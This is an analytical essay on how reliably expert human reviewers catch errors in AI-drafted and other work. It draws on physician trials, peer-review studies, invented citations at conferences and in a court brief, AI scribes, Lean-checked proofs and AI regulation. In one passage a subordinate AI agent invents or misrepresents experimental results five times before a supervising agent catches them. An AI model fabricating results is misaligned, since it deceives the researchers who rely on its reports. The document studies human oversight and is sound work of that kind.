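If general training leaves physicians open to flawed advice, a warning about a particular case might protect them better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint. They recruited 72 physicians with AI training and again gave them six cases with optional AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

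Half the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The other was a numerical accuracy rating for the specific case, with a red, amber or green light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

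This result gives some support to the view that the aim of checking matters, because the cues pointed physicians to the recommendations that deserved a closer look without teaching them any medicine. Physicians were scored on both flawed and sound cases, so becoming suspicious of everything could not explain their gain unless it barely lowered their scores on the sound cases. But the interval is wide, and because everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, we cannot tell from the trial which of them helped.

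It is also unclear how much of the checking the physicians did themselves. A physician who sees a red light may reason through the case again, or she may drop the recommendation only because the light is red, which would shift her trust from one AI system to three others. Relying on the lights would still help patients as long as the lights are right. But if all the models made the same mistake, she would see a green light beside a plausible error. Other models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than the mistakes language models make on their own, which could share a common source in their training data.

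### What a physician's signature adds

The most favourable evidence on human review comes from dictated clinical notes, which software has been transcribing for decades. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 physicians at two American health organisations. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician who had dictated it reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the text at each stage with their own careful transcript of the recording and counted the differences. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

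| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 8,161 | 468 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 of 217 |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 | 17 of 217 |

Human review removed 96% of the errors, but the physicians were responsible for only a small part of that. Transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors in the software's output. Physicians then removed 29% of what was left, or about half of the errors that were clinically significant. (These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce new errors.)

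Transcriptionists and physicians worked under different conditions, so their results don't show that transcriptionists check better. Transcriptionists worked on text in which about one word in 14 was wrong, and many of the errors were absurd. In one note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" had become "neck veins are evaluated". Physicians received text with about one error in 240 words, and the easy errors had already been removed. Transcriptionists also had advantages unrelated to medical expertise, since finding errors was their job and they could compare the text with the recording. Physicians had only their memory of a dictation they might have made days earlier.

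Physicians removed 20 of the 41 clinically significant errors (49%) but only 113 of the other 420 (27%). The experiments with trivia questions and stories left open whether experts are better at catching consequential errors. The dictated notes suggest that they are, although some physicians may have seen minor errors, such as a missing "the", and left them alone. The results for different kinds of note also support this conclusion. Physicians removed 59% of the remaining errors from notes of office visits, 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from reports of operations, but they removed close to half of the clinically significant errors in all three.

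Some of the failures seem to come from not reading the note, rather than from a semantic illusion. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A blank does not fit its context, so anyone who reads the sentence will probably notice it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some physicians reviewed their notes barely or not at all.

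Other errors were plausible enough to survive a careful reading. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. Like the wrong dose in the hospital letter, the shortened instruction looked ordinary, so no one could detect the mistake without the physician's memory of the order or the patient's record.

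Many hospitals have since moved to systems in which physicians dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves, without a transcriptionist. In an Australian study that Zhou and colleagues describe, emergency clinicians who worked this way took 18% longer than when they typed, and their documents contained 4.3 times as many errors. Physicians usually receive AI-drafted messages in the same way, with no one assigned to find the mistakes first.

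## Whether expert reviewers overlook errors or never check for them: peer review and legal filings

The physicians who signed notes with the transcriptionist's blanks still in them probably hadn't read those sentences, so the blanks are weak evidence of how well physicians read. It is also unclear whether anyone checked the faulty claim when a flawed study passes peer review or a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case. Those who think experts remain susceptible to plausible errors assume that a competent reader saw the error and accepted it. Others think catching errors depends on setting out to check, and they suspect that nobody did. Those who think deep knowledge protects readers can reply that the reader was an expert in a different subject.

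Peer review is a useful test because journals ask reviewers to criticise, so we can't explain a missed error by saying the reviewer was reading to learn or to get a letter sent.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

Medical journals have tested whether their reviewers find errors deliberately planted in a paper. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998) wrote a fictitious report of a trial of propranolol for migraine and sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers.

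The largest of these trials also tested training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) altered three published reports of randomised trials and sent them to BMJ reviewers one after another. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a full-day workshop, others received exercises to do at home, and a control group received no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later analysed which errors the reviewers had found.

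| Trial | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 who replied | 10 major, 13 minor | About 3.4 major |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 who replied | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper, before training | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 major |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper, two to three months after training | Those who continued | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.13 major (control), 3.14 (home exercises), 2.96 (workshop) |
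| Schroter and colleagues, third paper, about six months later | Those who continued | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.71 major (control), 3.37 (home exercises), 3.18 (workshop) |

(The figure for Baxt and colleagues is a weighted average of the rates they gave for reviewers who recommended acceptance, revision and rejection.)

Reviewers therefore reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. About two thirds of the reviewers in the migraine trial did not even point out that the results failed to support the conclusions.

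These results fit poorly with a simple version of the third view, since every reviewer was asked to criticise the paper. Godlee and colleagues also made some reviewers more accountable by asking them to sign their reports, and hid the authors' identities from others. Neither change affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

A defender of that view can reply that "criticise this paper" is a vague instruction, and that training made it more specific by covering what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Of the nine major errors in the next paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more than the control group did. They took no longer, so they had probably learned where to look rather than tried harder. But the training also taught them about trial methods, so the experiment can't show whether they improved because they knew more or because they searched in better places.

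By the third paper, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The trained reviewers' average had risen slightly, but the control group's had risen more. The papers may have differed in difficulty, and weaker reviewers had dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued. Only 48% of eligible reviewers had agreed to take part, so the BMJ's ordinary reviewers may have been somewhat worse than these volunteers.

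None of the trials measured false alarms, so a reviewer could object to a sound feature of a study without affecting her score. On the second paper, 92% of the reviewers who did the exercises and 84% of those who attended the workshop recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was the right recommendation, because the paper had nine major errors. But the researchers included no sound paper, so they couldn't tell whether training had improved reviewers' judgment or only made them harsher.

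### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

Reviewers may also have noticed more errors than they reported. In *The peer review drugs don't work*, published in Times Higher Education, Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described a study in which no reviewer found more than five of eight errors and a fifth of the reviewers found none. (He was probably recalling the trial by Godlee and colleagues, though he gave the number of reviewers as 300.) Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of those reviewers. She had judged the paper beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, which the journal never requested. She was sure that many others had done much the same.

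Smith answered that they had not, as far as he could remember, and that the BMJ had run similar studies more than once. Neither of them had evidence about what the other reviewers were thinking. Repeating the study would not settle the matter, because reviewers could stop early every time.

Reviewers who stop listing errors once they have decided to reject a paper could notice many more than they report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of reviewers notice six of the nine major errors, list three and recommend rejection, while the other 30% notice two and list both. Reviewers would then report an average of 2.7 errors, much as in the BMJ trial, but would have noticed an average of 4.8, or just over half.

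Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also missed errors, and they can't all have done so because they stopped once they had seen enough. A reviewer who thinks a paper deserves publication has no reason to leave the fatal flaws she noticed out of her report. In the migraine trial, the 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance reported only 17% of the major errors. In the BMJ trial, according to Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of those who did not reject pointed out that the randomisation was biased, although this was the error that reviewers caught most often overall.

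These reviewers failed to reject the papers partly because they had missed so much, so their rates can't represent reviewers in general. The rates do show that a substantial minority of qualified reviewers overlooked serious flaws or did not recognise them as serious. Greenhalgh's explanation probably applies to many of the others, so the published detection rates are best taken as minimum estimates of what reviewers noticed.

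How much this matters depends on what the review is for. A journal editor mainly needs a verdict, and three sound objections are enough to reject a paper. About three quarters of the untrained reviewers of the second paper met that standard. But when a physician edits an AI draft before sending it, any error she doesn't correct goes to the patient. If experts are used to reading for a verdict, they may stop too soon when the task is to correct the text.

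### Subject knowledge and knowledge of method

Most of the seeded errors took reasoning to detect, unlike Moses on the Ark, where a single word contradicts a fact the reader could recite. To see that a trial's randomisation was biased, a reviewer has to work out from the description how patients were assigned to groups and what could go wrong. She may therefore miss the error because she reasoned poorly or never learned the principle, not only because she failed to use knowledge she has.

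Schroter and colleagues deliberately chose papers about medical records and communication, topics that concern all of health care. The topics were therefore familiar to every reviewer, but the reviewers weren't specialists reading about their own research. Defenders of domain expertise can fairly object that many of the BMJ reviewers were experts in medicine who faced errors in methodology, and an excellent cardiologist may know little about how to run a trial. This objection applies less to the migraine trial, because emergency physicians treat migraine and the manuscript was of the kind their journal publishes.

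If the reply is right, reviewers with training in research methods should do better. Van Rooyen and colleagues found some support for this in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). In ratings of 286 pairs of reviews, reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on quality. Academic position, a doctorate and the number of papers a person reviewed each year made no detectable difference. Scores were one standard deviation lower at age 50 than at age 30.

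Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, did not find the same benefit. They studied 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers for a specialty journal. Neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal or statistics predicted how highly editors rated the reviews.

Both studies used ratings of quality, which reflect more than the number of errors found. In the BMJ trial, for example, constructive comments also raised the score. Both studies also compared experts with other experts, so a weak relation between rank and performance doesn't mean that a layperson would have done as well. The findings do suggest that seniority is a poor way to choose a reviewer.

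Journals may have contributed to the problem by choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject and then failing to direct them to a study's methods. In another abstract from the Peer Review Congress, Lebeau, Steinmann and Michael reported a survey of the editors of 119 clinical journals, 73% of whom replied. The editors valued expertise in the subject above expertise in research methods when they chose reviewers. Yet only 33% of their reviewer forms included important criteria for judging a study's design, and only 7% covered how the researchers had measured things. The survey and the first two trials all date from the 1990s, so the survey's findings make the low detection rates in those trials less surprising.

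Better forms may not be enough if reviewers ignore them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their studies. The NASA scientists had responded much better to their list of questions, but they went through it with the researchers present, which made it harder to ignore than an email.

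### Invented references at AI conferences

In January 2026, the company GPTZero published a list of 100 apparently nonexistent references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses the list, gives the number of affected papers as 53, while early press reports gave 51. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, so about 1% of those it scanned contained at least one invented reference.

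GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-generated material, including the one it used here, and gains publicity from a high count. Its software flagged references that it could not find through web searches, academic databases and digital identifiers. Employees then checked each one to exclude obscure but real sources. The company published the full text of every reference with its reasons, so anyone can look for mistakes. *Compound Deception* uses GPTZero's list for its analysis, so it does not provide an independent count.

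The conference told *Fortune* that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to produce the formatted entry. This point is reasonable, because a sound experiment remains sound when one entry in the bibliography is wrong. The conference also said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag invented material. That makes the misses look worse, though reviewers can be told to flag such material without being told to search for it.

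Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS expects reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer could meet this expectation without opening any of the paper's references.

It is tempting to read the list as evidence that reviewers missed 100 out of 100. But GPTZero looked only at accepted papers, so the list could not include any reference that had led reviewers to reject a paper or an author to correct it. If C is the number that reviewers caught and M the number they missed, the detection rate is

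C / (C + M)

If reviewers missed 100 invented references, their detection rate would be 0% if they caught none and 90% if they caught 900. No one has published the number caught. The number missed is also uncertain, because the software may have overlooked some invented references and authors may have added others when preparing the final version after review.

Results from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, do not show how often reviewers catch invented references. In December 2025, GPTZero reported that about 50 of 300 papers submitted there contained one. That is roughly 17%, compared with 1% of accepted papers at NeurIPS, but reviewers' checks may explain little of the difference. The conferences had different authors and deadlines, the 300 papers may not have been a fair sample, and careless authors probably write weaker papers, which reviewers reject for other reasons.

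*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 more papers with invented references at conferences of the ACL, the main association for research on computers and language. That count also leaves out whatever reviewers stopped.

Invented references are also very rare. The two human-written NeurIPS submissions that Kirgis and colleagues used for comparison had 52 and 69 references. If accepted papers average about 60, the 4,841 papers contained some 290,000 references, of which about one in 2,900 was on GPTZero's list. At two minutes per reference, a reviewer who looked up every one would spend nearly 100 hours for each invented reference she found, and few reviewers would think that a good use of their time.

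Most of the reviewers' misses, like the NASA scientists' failure to notice invented citations, were probably not semantic illusions, because an invented reference seldom contradicts anything the reader knows. Some faulty references do. "Attention Is All You Need" is the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and most machine-learning researchers could name at least its first author, Ashish Vaswani. If a bibliography credited it to another well-known researcher from the same company, a reviewer who knew the right name but read past the wrong one would have made the same mistake as someone who accepts Moses on the Ark. To count such cases, researchers would have to sort the faulty references by whether they distort a famous source, then ask the reviewers what they knew.

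The reviewers also may not have been experts on the papers they read. According to Kirgis and colleagues, submissions have grown so fast that conferences now match papers to reviewers automatically, and some reviewers are inexperienced or work in another area. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. The invented references therefore show what can get through a hurried process when nobody is assigned to check them, but they are weak evidence about what experts can detect when they look.

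### Researchers who judge work on their own question

Kirgis and colleagues gave reviewers much better conditions. They obtained the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models can adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data faces data unlike its training data. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, computing time for experiments and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded each paper as if for a conference.

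The graders rejected both papers. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on tabular data 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They found the experiments poorly motivated and thought the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. In the paper on tabular data, the agent had tried a few possible warning signals inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

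Deep knowledge may not be the only reason the graders did better than ordinary peer reviewers. They knew the question better than almost anyone, but they also had time and a clear reason to look for weaknesses. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They had also co-written the study, and some of its core team were already known to doubt that AI research will soon be automated. The study describes the papers as unambiguously poor, and the researchers have released the reviews so that others can judge.

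Much less knowledgeable readers might have rejected them too. The agent had sent its drafts to AI reviewers throughout the project, and its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. That program also raised many of the experts' objections, including that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that nothing could work. The experts differed mainly in knowing which objections were fatal, while the AI reviews listed those among many minor complaints. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Expertise seems to have helped more clearly with weighing flaws than with noticing them.

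The papers also lacked the fluency that makes plausible errors hard to see. Both graders complained about the writing, and one described it as "dense and heavily hedged". This may have made them more doubtful, as the grey script did for students who read the Moses question. The grading didn't test whether they would catch a single false claim partway through a smoothly written paper.

The two rejections also don't give a detection rate. Nobody had planted errors in the papers or mixed a sound paper in with them, so a grader who rejected everything would have got the same result. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft, so these errors never reached the graders.

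The study is still useful evidence that experts with time and a close interest in the question can recognise fundamentally weak AI work. They were judging whether the whole argument held together, and specialist knowledge probably matters most in that part of reviewing. The study is not evidence that they would also have noticed an invented reference.

### A brief that nobody checked

When lawyers file invented citations, it can also be unclear whether anyone checked them, but a court can require the lawyers to explain what happened. In 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in Los Angeles, submitted a ten-page brief in a dispute over access to documents. The lawyers came from two established firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions it cited did not exist. Michael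 Wilner, a retired magistrate judge handling the dispute for the court, explained in his ruling how the errors got in.

A lawyer at Ellis George had used several AI tools to produce an outline that contained the false citations. He sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who added the material to the brief. They did not know that it came from AI and did not ask. According to the ruling, apparently no one at either firm checked the research before filing the brief, although lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they submit.

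The lawyers missed the errors because they had not checked the citations against their sources. Each firm could assume that the other had done so. More legal knowledge would have done little to reveal that some of the cited decisions did not exist, but a simple search would have shown it.

Wilner then told the lawyers that he could not find two of the decisions. They removed those two and filed the brief again, with other AI-generated errors still in it. The second filing is harder to excuse than the first because the lawyers now had a specific warning that the citations were unreliable, which they apparently treated as a list of two corrections. Their failure to check even after this warning fits the third view better than either of the others. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs.

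One case can't show how often lawyers check citations or how well they do it. Courts learn only about invented citations that somebody caught, and GPTZero's list contains only those that reviewers let through, so neither source shows how often a profession catches them.

Wilner, who had decades of legal experience, read the false citations in earnest. He wrote in the ruling that the authorities in the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him. He found nothing wrong with them as he read, and discovered that they were false when he tried to look them up to learn more.

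## How much expert review can carry as the safeguard on AI-generated content

An organisation can't count on a reader happening to look up a citation, as Wilner did, so it has to estimate how many errors will remain after review. Published detection rates are only a rough guide, because they depend on the kind of error, how common errors are, and whether the reviewer has anything to compare the text with. Physicians in one simulation let through about two thirds of the faulty drafts, while physicians who signed dictated notes removed about half of the clinically significant errors that had reached them.

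### How many errors remain

In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them contain one error each. An expert reviewer who detects 60% of errors corrects 30 of those drafts, which cuts the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 2%. The other 20 still go out with an error and the expert's approval.

A second, equally good reviewer would find 12 of the remaining 20 errors and leave 8 if her misses were independent of the first reviewer's. But misses are usually correlated, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are 25 easy errors and 25 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still finds 60% overall, and the first still leaves 20, but 17.5 of those are hard. The second reviewer misses most of the same hard errors, so about 12.5 errors remain.

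The share of errors that both reviewers miss is

(1 − D₁)(1 − D₂) + cov(d₁, d₂)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the two reviewers' average detection rates, and the formula assumes that the reviewers work separately. The covariance, cov(d₁, d₂), is positive when both reviewers tend to find the same errors. In the example it is 0.09, which adds 4.5 errors to the 8.

The covariance can also be negative. If a second checker finds 90% of the errors that are hard for the expert and only 30% of the easy ones, 3.5 errors remain. A clerk who looks up every dose and reference might do this for a physician who reads for medical sense, and may therefore catch more of the errors the physician misses than a second physician would.

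| Who checks the 1,000 drafts | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One expert | 20 |
| Two experts whose misses are unrelated | 8 |
| Two experts who find the same errors hard | 12.5 |
| An expert and a checker who is strong where the expert is weak | 3.5 |

These figures assume that each reviewer works as hard as she would alone. The two law firms in the *Lacey* case could each have thought the other had checked the citations. If knowing about a colleague lowered each reviewer's detection rate to 40%, 18 errors would remain even if the reviewers' misses were unrelated. That is only slightly fewer than one careful reviewer would leave.

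A better AI model can reduce the number of errors that reach clients even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose that a new model makes errors in only 10 of the 1,000 drafts, and that the reviewer's detection rate falls to 40% because she rarely finds anything. Six errors remain instead of 20, so the organisation's clients are better off, but the reviewer now misses 60% of the errors instead of 40%.

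Finding each error also takes longer. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed studies of "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that pace, 1,000 drafts take 75 hours. The reviewer spends two and a half hours for every error she finds with the old model, and nearly 19 hours with the new one. At some point, thoroughly checking a smaller number of high-risk drafts probably makes more sense than having an expert skim them all.

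### Measuring a reviewer with seeded errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

1. Staff take a set of real AI drafts and verify every statement against the sources, correcting whatever is wrong.
2. They plant one error in some of the drafts, leave the others alone, and record what kind of error each one is.
3. They mix all these drafts into the reviewer's normal work. She knows that the organisation runs such tests but not which drafts belong to them.
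4. They hold back the test drafts after she has finished, so that no seeded error reaches a patient or a court.
5. They count the seeded errors that she flagged, and also the correct statements that she flagged by mistake.

The untouched drafts measure false alarms. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of the drafts with seeded errors and 5% of the sound ones, then 75% and 15% after a stern memo from management. Her detection rate has risen, but her ability to tell the two kinds of draft apart (d') has fallen from about 1.9 to 1.7, so the memo has only made her quicker to flag drafts.

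A small test gives only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. But at one seeded error per 100 drafts, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 drafts to encounter 100 errors. Most organisations will have to pool results from many reviewers and measure only the process as a whole.

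Planting more errors would measure a reviewer's detection rate sooner, but it would also make errors more common, and readers catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If one draft in 100 is naturally faulty, seeding one error per 100 drafts doubles the number a reviewer encounters. The result then applies only to how well she reads during the test, and an organisation that stopped seeding after a good score might lose some of that performance.

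Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Whoever plants an error has to be certain that it is wrong, which favours clear contradictions over doubtful inferences. A single altered word can clash with the rest of the draft, whereas every sentence may agree with the mistake when an AI system has misunderstood a case from the start. People also plant the errors they can think of, and most of the NASA scientists evidently hadn't thought to look for invented citations. Seeded errors are not always easy to find, though, since peer reviewers reported only a minority of those in the medical manuscripts. A partial remedy is to reuse real errors that a reviewer missed and a complaint or audit later revealed.

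A test without seeded errors is also possible. Two reviewers read the same real drafts separately and compare what they found. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then the total number of errors is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m

In the invented example, each reviewer finds 30 of the 50 errors. If their misses are unrelated, 18 of those errors are found by both, and the formula correctly gives a total of 50. But if half of the errors are hard for both reviewers, they have 22.5 in common and the formula gives 40. Together they have found 37.5, so they would conclude that 2.5 errors remain when 12.5 do. The method underestimates the remaining errors whenever reviewers share weaknesses. Giving both reviewers the same seeded errors can reveal the problem, because both would catch 45% of them rather than the 36% expected if their misses were unrelated.

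### Matching the check to the failure

Expert readers are best suited to catching errors of reasoning and misused concepts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues give an example from the earlier stage of their work, in which the system was asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The system described a test in which only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The scientist, who knew the work at first hand, saw that the answer left out the main preliminary test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array, and so got the order of events wrong. The AI developers on the team noticed only that the answer lacked detail and some crucial information. Looking up facts would not have replaced the scientist's judgment, because the scientist first had to know that another test existed.

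Checking references, doses and figures means looking them up, which a clerk with access to the record can do as well as a specialist. Software can check them first, so that people only need to inspect what it cannot match. Someone still has to read the sources that do exist, because a real reference may not support the claim attached to it, and judging this may require an expert.

Summaries call for comparison with the source. O´Kane and colleagues report hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the consultation, in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. They report omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. Evaluators considered 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. In a note of 40 sentences, those rates imply roughly a one in four chance of at least one serious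 hallucination, if such sentences are spread evenly across notes. (They may well cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the share of affected notes smaller.)

Expertise helps readers catch some of these errors. One transcription tool changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, which an orthodontist would probably notice. Omissions are harder to catch, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, because the clinician has to recognise that something is absent. If a note leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, it may contain no false statement for the clinician to notice.

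The obvious remedy is to check the note against the recording or transcript, but products differ in whether they keep either, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but leaves the clinician with only her memory of the conversation. A hospital could compromise by keeping recordings for a few days, or by keeping only a random sample for audit. Comparing the notes of two AI scribes is a poor substitute. Different scribes agreed on only 35.8% of statements about the same encounter, so the comparison would flag most of the note.

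### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stronger check than any of these. When a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every logical step, so verifying them doesn't depend on a reader's attention. OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 is a good test of how far Lean can replace expert readers, because only some of the results had Lean proofs.

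OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

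A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. A reviewer who misses an error that spreads like this may let through several false documents instead of one.

Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that credits experts. The three withdrawals also don't give an error rate, because nobody had read all of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results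 to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

Expert reading is the safeguard for those manuscripts, and some experts found them close to unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Text this obscure poses a different danger from fluent text. Readers are unlikely to accept a false step because it feels right, but they may give up before they reach it.

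A Lean proof does not settle everything either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a computer can verify a theorem while the written proof beside it is wrong. Their simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The false one has the same ingredients with the square in the wrong place, and a hurried reader could easily accept it, although setting x to 0 exposes it at once (it gives −1, and the original gives 1). They asked the chatbot to turn this proof into Lean. It produced a correct proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken.

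They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one estimate, the manuscript claims that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a certain result. The closest theorem in the Lean code assumes five, so it is weaker. A mathematician who trusted the Lean check and used the stronger version in her own work would be relying on a statement that the computer had not verified.

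Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The dispute is therefore about what the check covers. Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what the manuscript claims, and whether the result is new or important. This is much less work than checking every line of a proof, so it is a better use of an expert's time.

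The timing of the check also matters. For an earlier and much smaller release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October too. OpenAI went further with a later proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. It is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Other mathematicians object that secrecy makes needless errors more likely because it excludes people who might have found them.

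### What the rules ask of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

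These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Many everyday drafting tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

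Even where it applies, Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much on its own, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed flawed advice. The two-person rule is more concrete. Requiring two people to confirm a result separately should reduce the risk that one simply trusts the other, but it can't stop both from being misled by the same plausible error.

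The main guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. It is advisory, and courts and state authorities set the binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, she has to review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors of law or fact. But if she uses an AI tool to summarise many contracts, and has tested it on a smaller set and found it accurate, she does not always have to check every summary by hand.

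Sampling of this kind is reasonable, but a clean sample doesn't rule out a large number of errors. If she checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 120 faulty summaries in a set of 2,000 contracts. That estimate holds only if she would have noticed any error in the 50, which she can expect only if she compared each summary with its contract.

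### Necessary, or falsely reassuring

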